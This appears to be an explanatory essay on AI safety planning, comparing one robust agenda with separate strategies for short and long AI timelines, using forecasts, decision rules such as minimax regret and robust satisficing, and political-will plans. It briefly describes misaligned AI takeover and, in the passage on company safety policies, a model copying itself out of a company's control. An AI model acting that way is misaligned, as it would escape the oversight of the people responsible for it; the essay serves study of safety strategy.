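# One robust plan or a separate strategy for each future in AI safety

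## The choice and the uncertainty behind it

Researchers, company staff, officials and donors all work on AI safety, which aims to prevent large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence. One of the outcomes they most want to prevent is misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity. Much of the work has to begin before the dangerous systems exist, and nobody knows when they will arrive, how fast they will then improve, how hard it will be to give them the right goals, or how much governments will help. A plan that suits one set of answers may be useless under another.

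A scenario here is a possible future defined by a few features, such as when AI arrives and how governments react. Planners who don't know which scenario will occur can choose a robust agenda, which is one programme of work that does acceptably well in every scenario they consider, even if it is best in none. Or they can write a scenario-specific strategy for each future and commit people and money to each one. Such a strategy fits its own scenario closely but may be worth little in others, or even do harm. For example, a campaign that warns of catastrophe by 2028 could win emergency laws if the danger is real and near, but could discredit the campaigners for years if no catastrophe happens by then.

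Two options fall between one robust plan and a separate strategy for each future. A portfolio divides people and money among several strategies. An adaptive plan states in advance which observations, called signposts, will make planners change course, and what they will do instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted under human direction, suggests two signposts: AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. According to the review, either would force planners to revise plans that assume AGI is far off.

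The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that a plan is bad if it counts on having more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 with no fallback in case the decisive events come later. People who accept both criticisms can still disagree about whether one programme could avoid them or whether it takes two.

### Four uncertainties

A timeline is how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level. The level must be specified because AI that automates AI research and AI that transforms the world may arrive years apart. Timelines matter because some projects produce results only after years. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), written for the research group Forethought, gives examples that include founding a research field, completing a PhD and rising through the ranks of a government. Ord estimates that a book needs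 about five years from first plan to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so on his odds the book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. The book would not be worth starting for someone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive in 2027.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. It may last months or many years. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes it from the timeline using a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so yields better models. Whether the loop speeds up depends partly on how much the extra labour can achieve without a matching increase in computing power for experiments. In a takeoff of a few months, legislators will hardly have time to respond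 to a first accident, and the safeguards that matter are those companies have already built. Over ten years, people can watch weaker systems fail, repair them and write laws, so training regulators becomes a good use of money.

Even a single detailed scenario leaves the length of takeoff uncertain. In AI 2027, a widely read scenario of fast progress, coding is fully automated and superintelligence arrives within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

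Another uncertainty is the difficulty of alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals match what its makers intend. If alignment is easy, careful use of companies' existing training methods, with good tests for failures, may be enough, and a year's delay would help little. If it is hard, those methods may produce systems that pass the tests and still have the wrong goals, so it would be better to focus on basic research and gaining time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, hold that companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their own researchers. They therefore urge an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. A reader who thinks alignment is easy could accept every date in their forecast and still see much less reason for the pause.

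The last uncertainty is political will, meaning how far governments and voters would go to restrain AI development if they had to make sacrifices to do it. A draft treaty would be of little use if no major power would sign one, but it could be among the most useful documents in the field if several governments were looking for a text.

These uncertainties are linked. If transformative AI arrived in 2028, Ord would expect the US president, leading companies and main technologies to be much the same as today. By 2035, he points out, unemployment could be in double digits and public feeling about AI very strong, which would make regulation possible that isn't possible now. China might lead in chips, and people who had spent the 2020s warning of imminent danger might have lost their audience. The state of the world also affects when transformative AI arrives, because governments or companies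 that chose to slow development would delay it. Many published forecasts assume that none will.

Planners call a situation like this deep uncertainty, meaning that the decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. More information does not reliably bring agreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

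### Current forecasts

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people forecasting different things. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* by predicting "AGI 2027" (artificial general intelligence) but, as Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, did not define the term. Lee compares this prediction with those of LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in spring 2026. LEAP's definition requires AGI to outdo top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast was an even chance of AGI arriving by 2050.

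The wording of a survey question can change the forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work.

Forecasters are often far less certain than their reputations suggest. Ord's Forethought essay centres on a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027 and is a leading figure among those who expect AI soon. He forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single likeliest year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his central 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. His forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during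 the next, and the rest later.

Ord's own distribution for the arrival of transformative AI is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. For comparison, he cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly come by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is at the other end of the range, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

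The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, revises its forecasts every few months. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave dates for an Automated Coder, an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The three work together, share a model and assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their results:

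| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early ends of the three ranges lie within half a year of one another. The late ends are forty years apart. (Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 at the turn of the year, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.)

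In November the evaluation nonprofit METR, which had unusually close access to Anthropic, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). AI itself probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent more of it. These findings describe the present pace and do not predict when any milestone will be reached. They are also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

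The AI Futures Project published its new forecast five days later. Its main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of the forecasters now expect this in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone close to the one in Ord's essay. They say that they published in a hurry and that METR's result had surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. After a miss that large, the model's next output is a weak basis for confidence in either direction.

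Others changed their views less, or only on some questions. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Davidson updated strongly towards early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an accelerating takeoff after it. He argues that a doubling of speed rules out the strictest theories of a computing bottleneck, but that computing power could still limit progress later.

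METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates its best-known measure, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. That length now doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached roughly a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Progress is slower on work without a checkable answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Choosing a research direction also has no checkable answer, so how soon AI can take over AI research depends a good deal on whether progress on such work catches up.

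The sharpest doubts come from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI's data implied for the same models and 41 times what Google's did. These gaps are a reason to be wary of treating a benchmark as a description of everyday office work. They do not settle the dates, because Naam had almost no comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, and the objections he lists include the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead and that some of the internal tasks were impossible.

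The forecasts with the latest dates deserve some discount, since the LEAP panel answered half a year before METR's assessment and the big survey is three years old. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the preceding 18 months. But even the upper end of the AI Futures Project's range leaves a 35% chance that AI surpassing top experts arrives in 2028 or later, so a planner who accepts the most alarming of these forecasts still has more than one future to plan for.

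### Who is deciding

The best strategy can differ for the field as a whole, for one organisation and for one person, even if all of them believe the same forecast. The field can pursue several strategies at once because different people pursue them. An organisation has less flexibility because it has a payroll, a reputation and a limited set of skills. A laboratory that builds safeguards for next year, for example, may be badly suited to founding university departments. A person has only one career, which is hard to divide among strategies. One person's work also barely changes the field's total effort, so their best choice depends heavily on what everyone else is already doing and may look lopsided on its own. Ord treats the community's portfolio and the individual's contribution as separate questions largely for this reason.

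Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision-makers who accept the same forecasts may still choose differently, because they differ in what they value, what they can do and how much risk they will bear. For instance, the head of an AI company and a research funder may face different limits on how quickly they can act.

### An invented example

A small example with made-up numbers illustrates the choice. Suppose there are only two scenarios. In the short one, AI research is automated within two years; in the long one, after ten. A planner has a fixed budget and three strategies. Sprint is a crash programme for the short scenario. Build is training people and founding institutions. General is evaluation, monitoring and security, which are useful whenever AI arrives. A strategy's score is the number of percentage points by which it reduces the risk of catastrophe, so a score of 6 would bring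 a risk of 30% down to 24%.

| Strategy | Short: within two years | Long: after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 6 | 1 |
| Build | 0 | 8 |
| General | 4 | 4 |

Sprint and Build are strategies for specific scenarios, and General is a robust agenda. Each score measures leverage, the good that a given effort does if that scenario happens. Regret is how much less a strategy achieves in a scenario than the best available strategy would have. The table doesn't include the probabilities of the scenarios, and the forecasters above would disagree widely about them.

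## The case for one agenda that works in every future

A planner who cannot estimate those probabilities can still see that General never scores below 4, while Sprint can drop to 1 and Build to 0. People who favour a robust agenda would give up the best result in any one future to avoid guessing which future will come. Google DeepMind has a similar motive for its "anytime" approach, which aims for safeguards that a company could put in place quickly if dangerous AI came soon.

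### Why not bet on a forecast

AI forecasters have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 AI timeline predictions in which experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, and like old predictions that had already failed. Some forecasters do well on short, precise questions, such as whether a model will reach a given test score by a given year, but that doesn't show they can predict when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of specific years as a weak signal and put much more trust in measured trends in computing power and investment.

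*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (Katzke, 2024), written for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, adds evidence from tournaments that AI is hard to forecast. In a tournament on AI progress that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran in 2019, the forecasts narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of different AI questions, rated Metaculus's forecasts more favourably but agreed that questions about AI tend to be harder than most. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought skilled forecasters and subject experts together and rewarded them for persuading one another. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction from AI.

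The 2019 tournament is old, and most of the more recent errors Todd found were underestimates of progress. Forecasters can partly correct for a bias like that. Their record is a good reason not to base everything on one date, but it doesn't mean we have to treat 2027 and 2060 as equally likely.

### Agreeing on a plan without agreeing on the odds

People who disagree about the future may still be able to agree on what to do. In the invented example, suppose two colleagues control the budget and compare strategies by expected value, the average of a strategy's scores weighted by the probability of each scenario. One gives the short future a 20% chance and gets expected values of 6.4 for Build, 4 for General and 2 for Sprint. The other gives it an 80% chance and gets 5 for Sprint, 4 for General and 1.6 for Build. Each ranks General second and the other's favourite last, so they could agree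 to fund General without settling their disagreement about timelines.

*Agreeing on robust decisions*, a World Bank working paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, starts from the same difficulty in public investment. People with different priorities already struggle to agree, and deep uncertainty about the climate casts doubt on every plan presented as optimal. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes two ways planners go wrong when they try to settle the forecast before acting. Some never agree on the assumptions and end in gridlock. Others agree on a forecast, become overconfident and have no plan when events depart from it.

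Mengesha finds this weakness in the safety policies of the leading AI companies, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. These policies contain clear triggers for each company's own decisions, but little about what companies, cloud providers and governments would do together once prevention had failed, for example if a model copied itself out of a company's control but then failed to improve itself. Mengesha calls this the robustness gap. Organisations that each perfect their own response may duplicate work, adopt incompatible procedures or leave gaps that nobody covers. Experiments with games about climate change point to a further danger, that players stop contributing to the common defence when they don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies, even if they would all prefer to cooperate.

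Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and companies and agencies would file plans stating what they would do in each one and what would trigger it. This supports shared planning more than it supports a single agenda, because each plan would contain a separate response for each scenario. Participants would share the scenarios and the procedure for comparing plans, but they could still prepare for quite different futures.

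The practical case for a single agenda is stronger inside one organisation. Sarma and colleagues warn that starting and stopping research programmes and training schemes as forecasts shift is costly. Kokotajlo, for example, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, then moved his Automated Coder forecast about two years earlier in 2026. An institute that rebuilt its programme around each revision would have changed direction twice in about a year. With one agenda, it could have kept its staff and given funders and officials the same message throughout.

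Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking their abilities and forums for international coordination. They expect these investments to be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it arrives by a technical route that nobody now expects, because none of them depends on a particular kind of AI.

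They also consider a simpler argument, that planners should assume AGI is near because preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early. They object that this reasoning could justify almost any level of precaution. Early regulation also does harm, including preventing some research from ever starting, and this harm is hard to measure. They make an exception for security and safety measures, which they would base on the shorter of the plausible timelines.

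### Three rules for choosing

Expected value requires a probability for each scenario. Two other rules do without one.

Under minimax regret, the planner picks the strategy whose largest regret in any scenario is smallest. In the short future the best score is 6, so the regrets are 0 for Sprint, 2 for General and 6 for Build. In the long future the best score is 8, so the regrets are 7 for Sprint, 4 for General and 0 for Build.

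Satisficing means setting a standard for what is good enough and accepting a strategy that meets it. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend robust satisficing, in which the planner looks for the option that gives a good enough outcome under the widest set of circumstances. Suppose good enough means cutting the risk by at least 3 percentage points.

| Strategy | Expected value, with a 30% chance of the short future | Largest regret | Lowest score | At least 3 in both futures? |
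|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 2.5 | 7 | 1 | No |
| Build | 5.6 | 6 | 0 | No |
| General | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes |

A planner who accepts the 30% and maximises expected value picks Build, while one who minimises the maximum regret picks General. General is also the only strategy that meets the standard of 3 in both futures.

General's expected value is 4 whatever the odds. Build does better if the short future has less than a 50% chance, and Sprint does better if it has more than a 60% chance, so General is the best of the three only between those odds. If a planner must choose just one of these strategies, General is justified only if the odds fall in that narrow range or there is a reason to use a rule other than expected value.

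### Robust Decision Making

Real planning problems have far more than two futures. Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around 2000 to handle such problems. RAND staff use it in water planning, energy and coastal protection, according to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025). Robert Lempert, one of its developers, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions (Lempert 2025, in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*).

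The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad explain the method through a study of climate policy that Lempert wrote with David Robalino (Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*). The steps are:

1. List the candidate strategies. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two.
2. Generate many futures without assigning them probabilities. The two researchers let the uncertain quantities in an economic model vary within plausible ranges. A search algorithm then chose 1,611 combinations to stand for the full range.
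3. Score every strategy in every future. Their measure was regret.
4. Find the conditions under which the favoured strategy fails. Here the tax alone could do worse than the combined policy if people's preferences varied and if, in addition, the technology brought increasing returns to scale or people learned about it by adopting it.
5. Repair the strategy or invent a new one, look for futures in which it fails, and repeat.

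Planners can bring probabilities back in at the end. Robalino and Lempert mapped which policy did better under different odds of severe climate damage and of an economy that broke the classical assumptions. The combined policy did best when both probabilities were moderate or large. With a map like this, planners don't have to agree on exact probabilities, because they can see how far the odds would have to move to change the decision. In the invented example, they could choose between Build and General by judging only whether the short future was more or less than 50% likely.

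#### An AI safety agenda put through the steps

Suppose an institute favours General, its programme of evaluation, monitoring and security, and lists Sprint and Build as the alternatives. It might generate futures by combining four possible dates for the automation of AI research, three lengths of takeoff and three levels of alignment difficulty. Adding two levels of political will and whether AI companies admit outside evaluators would bring the total to 144 combinations. The features need to vary together because they affect one another. Katzke points out that a planner might generally prefer late AGI, but prefer early AGI if alignment turned out to be easy.

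The number of possible combinations can quickly become unmanageable. Katzke describes a study of EU competition law with 486 combinations and another of high-level AI with 15,116,544. For the larger set, the researchers surveyed experts about what they expected and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured the main clusters of opinion. As predictions, those four are only as good as the experts' forecasts, which scenarios were meant to avoid relying on. RDM avoids this problem by using a computer to test strategies against a large sample of futures.

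Scoring is the hardest step to apply to AI. Robalino and Lempert had an economic model they could run 1,611 times. Sarma and colleagues found that independent researchers had not systematically tested even the influential models of AI timelines. A model that estimated how many percentage points an evaluations budget would change risk by would need many more assumptions, so the scores would mostly be expert guesses.

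Suppose the institute does this anyway and finds that General fails mainly when automation comes soon and the leading company shuts outsiders out. The reason is easy to see, since evaluators can't test a model they can't reach. (METR's October assessment depended on access that Anthropic had chosen to give.) The institute could repair General by spending part of its budget now on contracts and laws that guarantee access. It would have less left for the evaluations themselves, so its scores elsewhere would fall slightly. With more invented numbers:

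| Strategy | Short, outsiders admitted | Short, outsiders shut out | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Build | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| General | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| General, with access secured early | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

The repaired agenda is the only strategy that scores at least 3 in all three futures. The institute would then look for a future in which it fails. For instance, a government might take over the leading project and cancel the contracts. The institute would add that future to the next round, and repeat the process until the improvements become small or the analysis becomes too expensive.

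### Which futures, and which measure

General passed in every future until someone thought of one in which a company shuts outsiders out. "Works in every future" therefore means only that a plan works in the futures its planners have listed. A computer can produce thousands of combinations that nobody would have thought to examine, including uncomfortable ones, but it can only vary the features people give it.

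A supporter could reply that a strategy that does acceptably in a wide range of known futures is also more likely to avoid disaster in unknown ones. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this argument and are not sure they would endorse it. The argument seems most plausible when the unknown future resembles the known ones. If the future instead brings something that defeats the whole agenda, such as a ban on outside evaluators, doing well in the known futures would help little.

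Whether to repair the agenda also depends on how planners measure robustness. In the table above, the repaired agenda is the only one that scores at least 3 in every future, so planners who require that minimum would choose it. But its largest regret is 4.5, in the long future, compared with 4 for the unrepaired version. Planners who use minimax regret would therefore leave General as it was.

Economists who work on climate policy have the same difficulty. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reviews methods for handling uncertainty in models that combine the climate and the economy. One method is maximin, which chooses the strategy with the best worst case. The review finds that maximin's recommendations are often too conservative, and that the usual methods for deep uncertainty don't give policymakers a unique robust answer.

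Another weakness of regret is that it depends on which strategies are being compared. Mogensen and Thorstad think this is serious enough to reject regret as the standard for what is satisfactory. Suppose we add a fourth strategy to the example with two futures. Halt, a campaign for an emergency international stop to AI development, scores 12 in the short future and 0 in the long one. Because 12 is now the best score in the short future, General's largest regret rises from 4 to 8. Sprint's stays at 7, Halt's is 8 and Build's is 12. Minimax regret now favours Sprint over General, although neither strategy's scores have changed and the planner doesn't choose Halt. A fixed standard of 3 points avoids this problem because General is still the only strategy that meets it in both futures.

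Lempert and his colleagues answer some of this in a passage that Mogensen and Thorstad quote. They say that RDM reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider, and they deny that it determines the best strategy. On that view, it is useful to know when measures rank strategies differently. The institute learns that securing access early would protect it against secrecy but lead to somewhat worse results in the long future, and it can decide whether to accept that trade-off. But this also means RDM alone can't show that a robust agenda is the right choice. Planners still need a reason to care more about avoiding poor results than about the average.

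### Is "good enough" acceptable when the stakes are extreme?

The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, gives the standard advice that planners should make their best guess at the probabilities and values, then maximise expected value. Robust decision making (RDM) responds to the worry that a policy can look best on one guess and be disastrous on others that the evidence doesn't rule out.

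Extreme stakes make both positions look more urgent. At a 30% chance of the short future, choosing General over Build gives up 1.6 percentage points of risk reduction. If the catastrophe is human extinction, that amounts to nearly 130 million expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive. It seems strange to call General good enough with that many more expected deaths. But this objection has force only if planners have good grounds for thinking the chance is 30% rather than 70%, because at 70% choosing Build over General loses the same 1.6 points. The forecasts give reasons for both figures.

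A more technical objection is that robustness relies on implicit probabilities. A planner who prefers the strategy that passes in the most futures is giving each future equal weight. With one short future and one long one, Sprint and Build each pass in one. If the planner splits the long future in two according to which party is in government, Build passes in two and Sprint still passes in one. Describing the long future in more detail has in effect given it twice the weight of the short one.

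Planners can count plausible sets of odds instead of futures, and prefer the strategy that does acceptably under the most sets. The statistician Leonard Savage objected to this too, because anyone who gives weights to several possible probabilities can average them into a single one. Half the weight on 20% and half on 60%, for example, gives 40%.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that when evidence is vague, perhaps no single set of odds is correct, and the right response is to consider the whole range. The weights would then measure how much of the range supports a strategy, rather than the probability that a given set of odds is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this is. Writers on RDM often call the probabilities unknown, which suggests that true probabilities exist. The reply is also much weaker for planners who count futures, because exactly one future will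 happen.

A planner who values robustness could look for the strategy that is best under the widest range of odds, or for one that is good enough under the widest range. Mogensen and Thorstad defend the second approach, robust satisficing, by comparing the choice to an election in which each plausible set of odds has one vote. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone. If someone offers two versions of the subsidy, the 60% may split evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Approval voting, which lets voters approve every option they find acceptable, largely avoids this problem, and robust satisficing works in a similar way. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that some other voting method, with no standard of acceptability, might be better still.

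They have a separate reason for using a fixed standard where catastrophe is possible. If the Earth were about to become uninhabitable and nobody could prevent it, everyone's regret would be zero because no option would have done better, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. For AI safety, this suggests setting the standard by the risk that remains, which can be very demanding. If the risk starts at 30%, even the best strategy lowers it only to 24% in the short future and 22% in the long one. Someone who finds anything above 10% unacceptable would reject every strategy in both futures. Ranking strategies by how often they pass would then make them all equal to doing nothing. Planners would then need either a better strategy or a rule that counts partial progress.

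*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* offers a way to keep both Broome's principle and RDM. It treats methods like RDM as practical procedures, while allowing that the right action may always be the one with the highest expected value. People who care about their families usually do better by acting out of love than by calculating expected benefits. Similarly, an institution might get closer to the highest expected value by stress-testing its plans than by building an elaborate model of probabilities. Such a model would take a lot of resources to build, and it could do worse than a simpler method if it overfits sparse data.

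This seems the most defensible version of the case, but it turns the dispute into an empirical question on which there is little evidence. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has been able to observe the long-run results of decisions made with RDM. The studies they know of examine how people use the method and what users think of it. The paper on heuristics also notes that groups find it hard to agree on what would be satisfactory. That weakens the promise of agreement, since colleagues who no longer argue about timelines may still disagree about whether the standard should be 3 points or 5.

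### Whether such an agenda exists

In the example, General is assumed to score well in both futures, but real work can help in one future and do harm in another. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, roughly estimated that each extra year of alignment research would cut the risk from superintelligent AI by one percentage point. Delaying such AI by a year would therefore reduce total risk if other dangers, such as engineered diseases, added less than a point in that time, and increase it if they added more. McAleese instead recommended "robustly positive actions", including work on AI safety and governance. But each of these broad categories contains some projects that would take months and others that would take decades.

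Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the investments they recommend would not mature in time under the shortest credible timelines. They still think the collection is valuable as a portfolio, which makes it partly a set of bets on different futures. Katzke doubts that planners will find a strategy that works in every scenario, and expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others. Planners would then need forecasts again to decide which group of scenarios was more likely.

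## The case for a separate strategy for each future

If Katzke is right that most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, planners could stop looking for one that works in all of them and write a good strategy for each instead. The invented example shows what they might gain. General comes first only when the chance of the short future is between 50% and 60%, and even then it leads the next best strategy by at most about a third of a percentage point. If the chance is 10%, General is 3.2 points behind Build.

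A compromise does worst when different futures call for opposite actions. *AGI Timelines in Governance* (Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c, 2022) gives the example of a donor who thinks the field badly needs a certain organisation but can find only good, not ideal, founders. If AGI is 20 years away, the donor should probably wait a couple of years for better founders. If it is five years away, the donor should fund the available founders now. Giving them half the money would be a poor choice in both cases, since it would produce a weak organisation early and leave less suitable founders in charge of it later.

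Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is based on the same premise, that short and long timelines call for different strategies. It is harder to determine how much those strategies should differ.

### A strategy for each side of 2030

Campos was answering the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had said that the right actions are mostly insensitive to timelines. Campos thought this was wrong for differences of more than a couple of years. He compared a future in which AGI arrives before about 2030 with one in which it arrives later:

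| | AGI before 2030 | AGI after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely builders | One of fewer than 15 companies already trying | Possibly a newer company or a government, with China likelier to lead |
| Supply of AI chips | A few firms control it | More suppliers |
| Work to favour | Persuading staff at AI companies, improving company governance, recruiting senior researchers and others who can contribute soon | Building a wider community, forming ties with Chinese researchers, working with national governments |
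| Public warnings about AGI | Avoid them | Make them, with the emphasis on the risks |
| New organisations | Start with the founders available | Wait for better ones |

Most of this follows from how many people campaigners have to persuade and how long that takes. With fewer than 15 companies in the race, each researcher who starts to take the danger seriously may affect how someone builds AGI, but persuading one researcher achieves much less when there are 50 companies and several governments. An undergraduate who becomes interested in AI safety may need many years to do their best work, so recruiting undergraduates helps mainly if AGI arrives later.

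Public warnings are the clearest example of advice that reverses from one future to another. It is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without explaining why it is powerful, so in the earlier future a warning might persuade governments to join the race. In the later future, governments will know about that power anyway, and a warning can at least tell them about the risks.

Campos attached probabilities to his advice, such as 90% for general community building and 60% for avoiding public warnings. Each is the probability that the strategy is more promising on one side of 2030 than on the other, and doesn't measure how much more promising it is. Someone could be 90% sure of a trivial advantage, and a compromise would then sacrifice almost nothing. Campos gave hardly any estimates of size, except for his guess that, over the following five years, winning over a senior researcher would be worth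 at least ten times as much as winning over a junior one. If most of the differences are that large, a compromise would sacrifice a lot, but he didn't try to show that they are.

Events have also shown that the date of AGI doesn't settle the strategy by itself. Campos gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effects if AGI came before 2030, because campaigns take years to change public opinion. Less than four years later, the White House was responding to Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, in ways that, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. AI development also slowed for a time. Campos's forecast may still come true, since by strong effects he meant those of rules such as making companies isolate their best models during training. But anyone who took a short timeline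 as a reason to ignore governments would have been badly prepared. Campos's advice against public warnings is also out of date, since he meant it to apply only while governments knew little about AGI.

A commenter on the post objected that nobody should plan around a single date when the date is so uncertain. Risky projects that look good if AGI is certain to come soon may do more harm in the slower futures than good in the fast ones. Campos agreed that large funders should consider the whole range of dates. Although his own timelines were fairly short, he wanted them to pay for some work suited to long ones, such as AI safety in China. He thought this would take too many resources for individuals and single organisations, and advised them to pick a year and aim to solve their part of the problem by then.

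Delaney divides the work similarly in *What timelines to act on*, arguing that people at leading AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is.

### Sorting futures by political will

A later scheme, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), sorts futures by political will instead of by date. It describes five plans, ordered from the most will to the least. With more will, developers have more lead time, meaning time to work on safety before a less careful rival overtakes them.

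| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Slow the takeoff, keep it under control and invest heavily in safety |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Secure a lead and use it for a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Spend the lead on misalignment, then hand over to AI systems quickly, even if the methods are makeshift |
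| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Use a limited share of computing power to reduce risk, get useful research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to increase political will |

The handover in Plans C and D is the point at which people rely on AI systems to carry on the safety work themselves.

These plans are a better argument against compromise than Campos's table. With ten years, researchers who discover a serious flaw in a model can stop, work out the cause and train a new one with a different design. With two months they can't, so they need existing methods and some way to judge whether an AI system is trustworthy enough to take over the research. That handover would be rushed and makeshift, and it would be reckless for anyone who had ten years. A two-year programme, the obvious compromise, would finish too late for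 Plan C and waste most of the time available under Plan A.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. He considers Plan D roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Despite the low estimate for Plan A, he recommends that most effort go towards Plans C and D. That would make sense if a strong international agreement is unlikely and a few determined people inside a company can achieve a lot.

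### *AI 2040* and its rival plans

In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors, led by Thomas Larsen, developed the idea at much greater length in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Larsen, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), wants the transition to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

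The plans in *AI 2040* also have letters, but they are choices that the US government faces in 2029. Greenblatt's earlier plans cover what people who work on safety should do with whatever political will they find. A president can choose the new Plan A, but a small research institute has to treat it as a future that may or may not happen.

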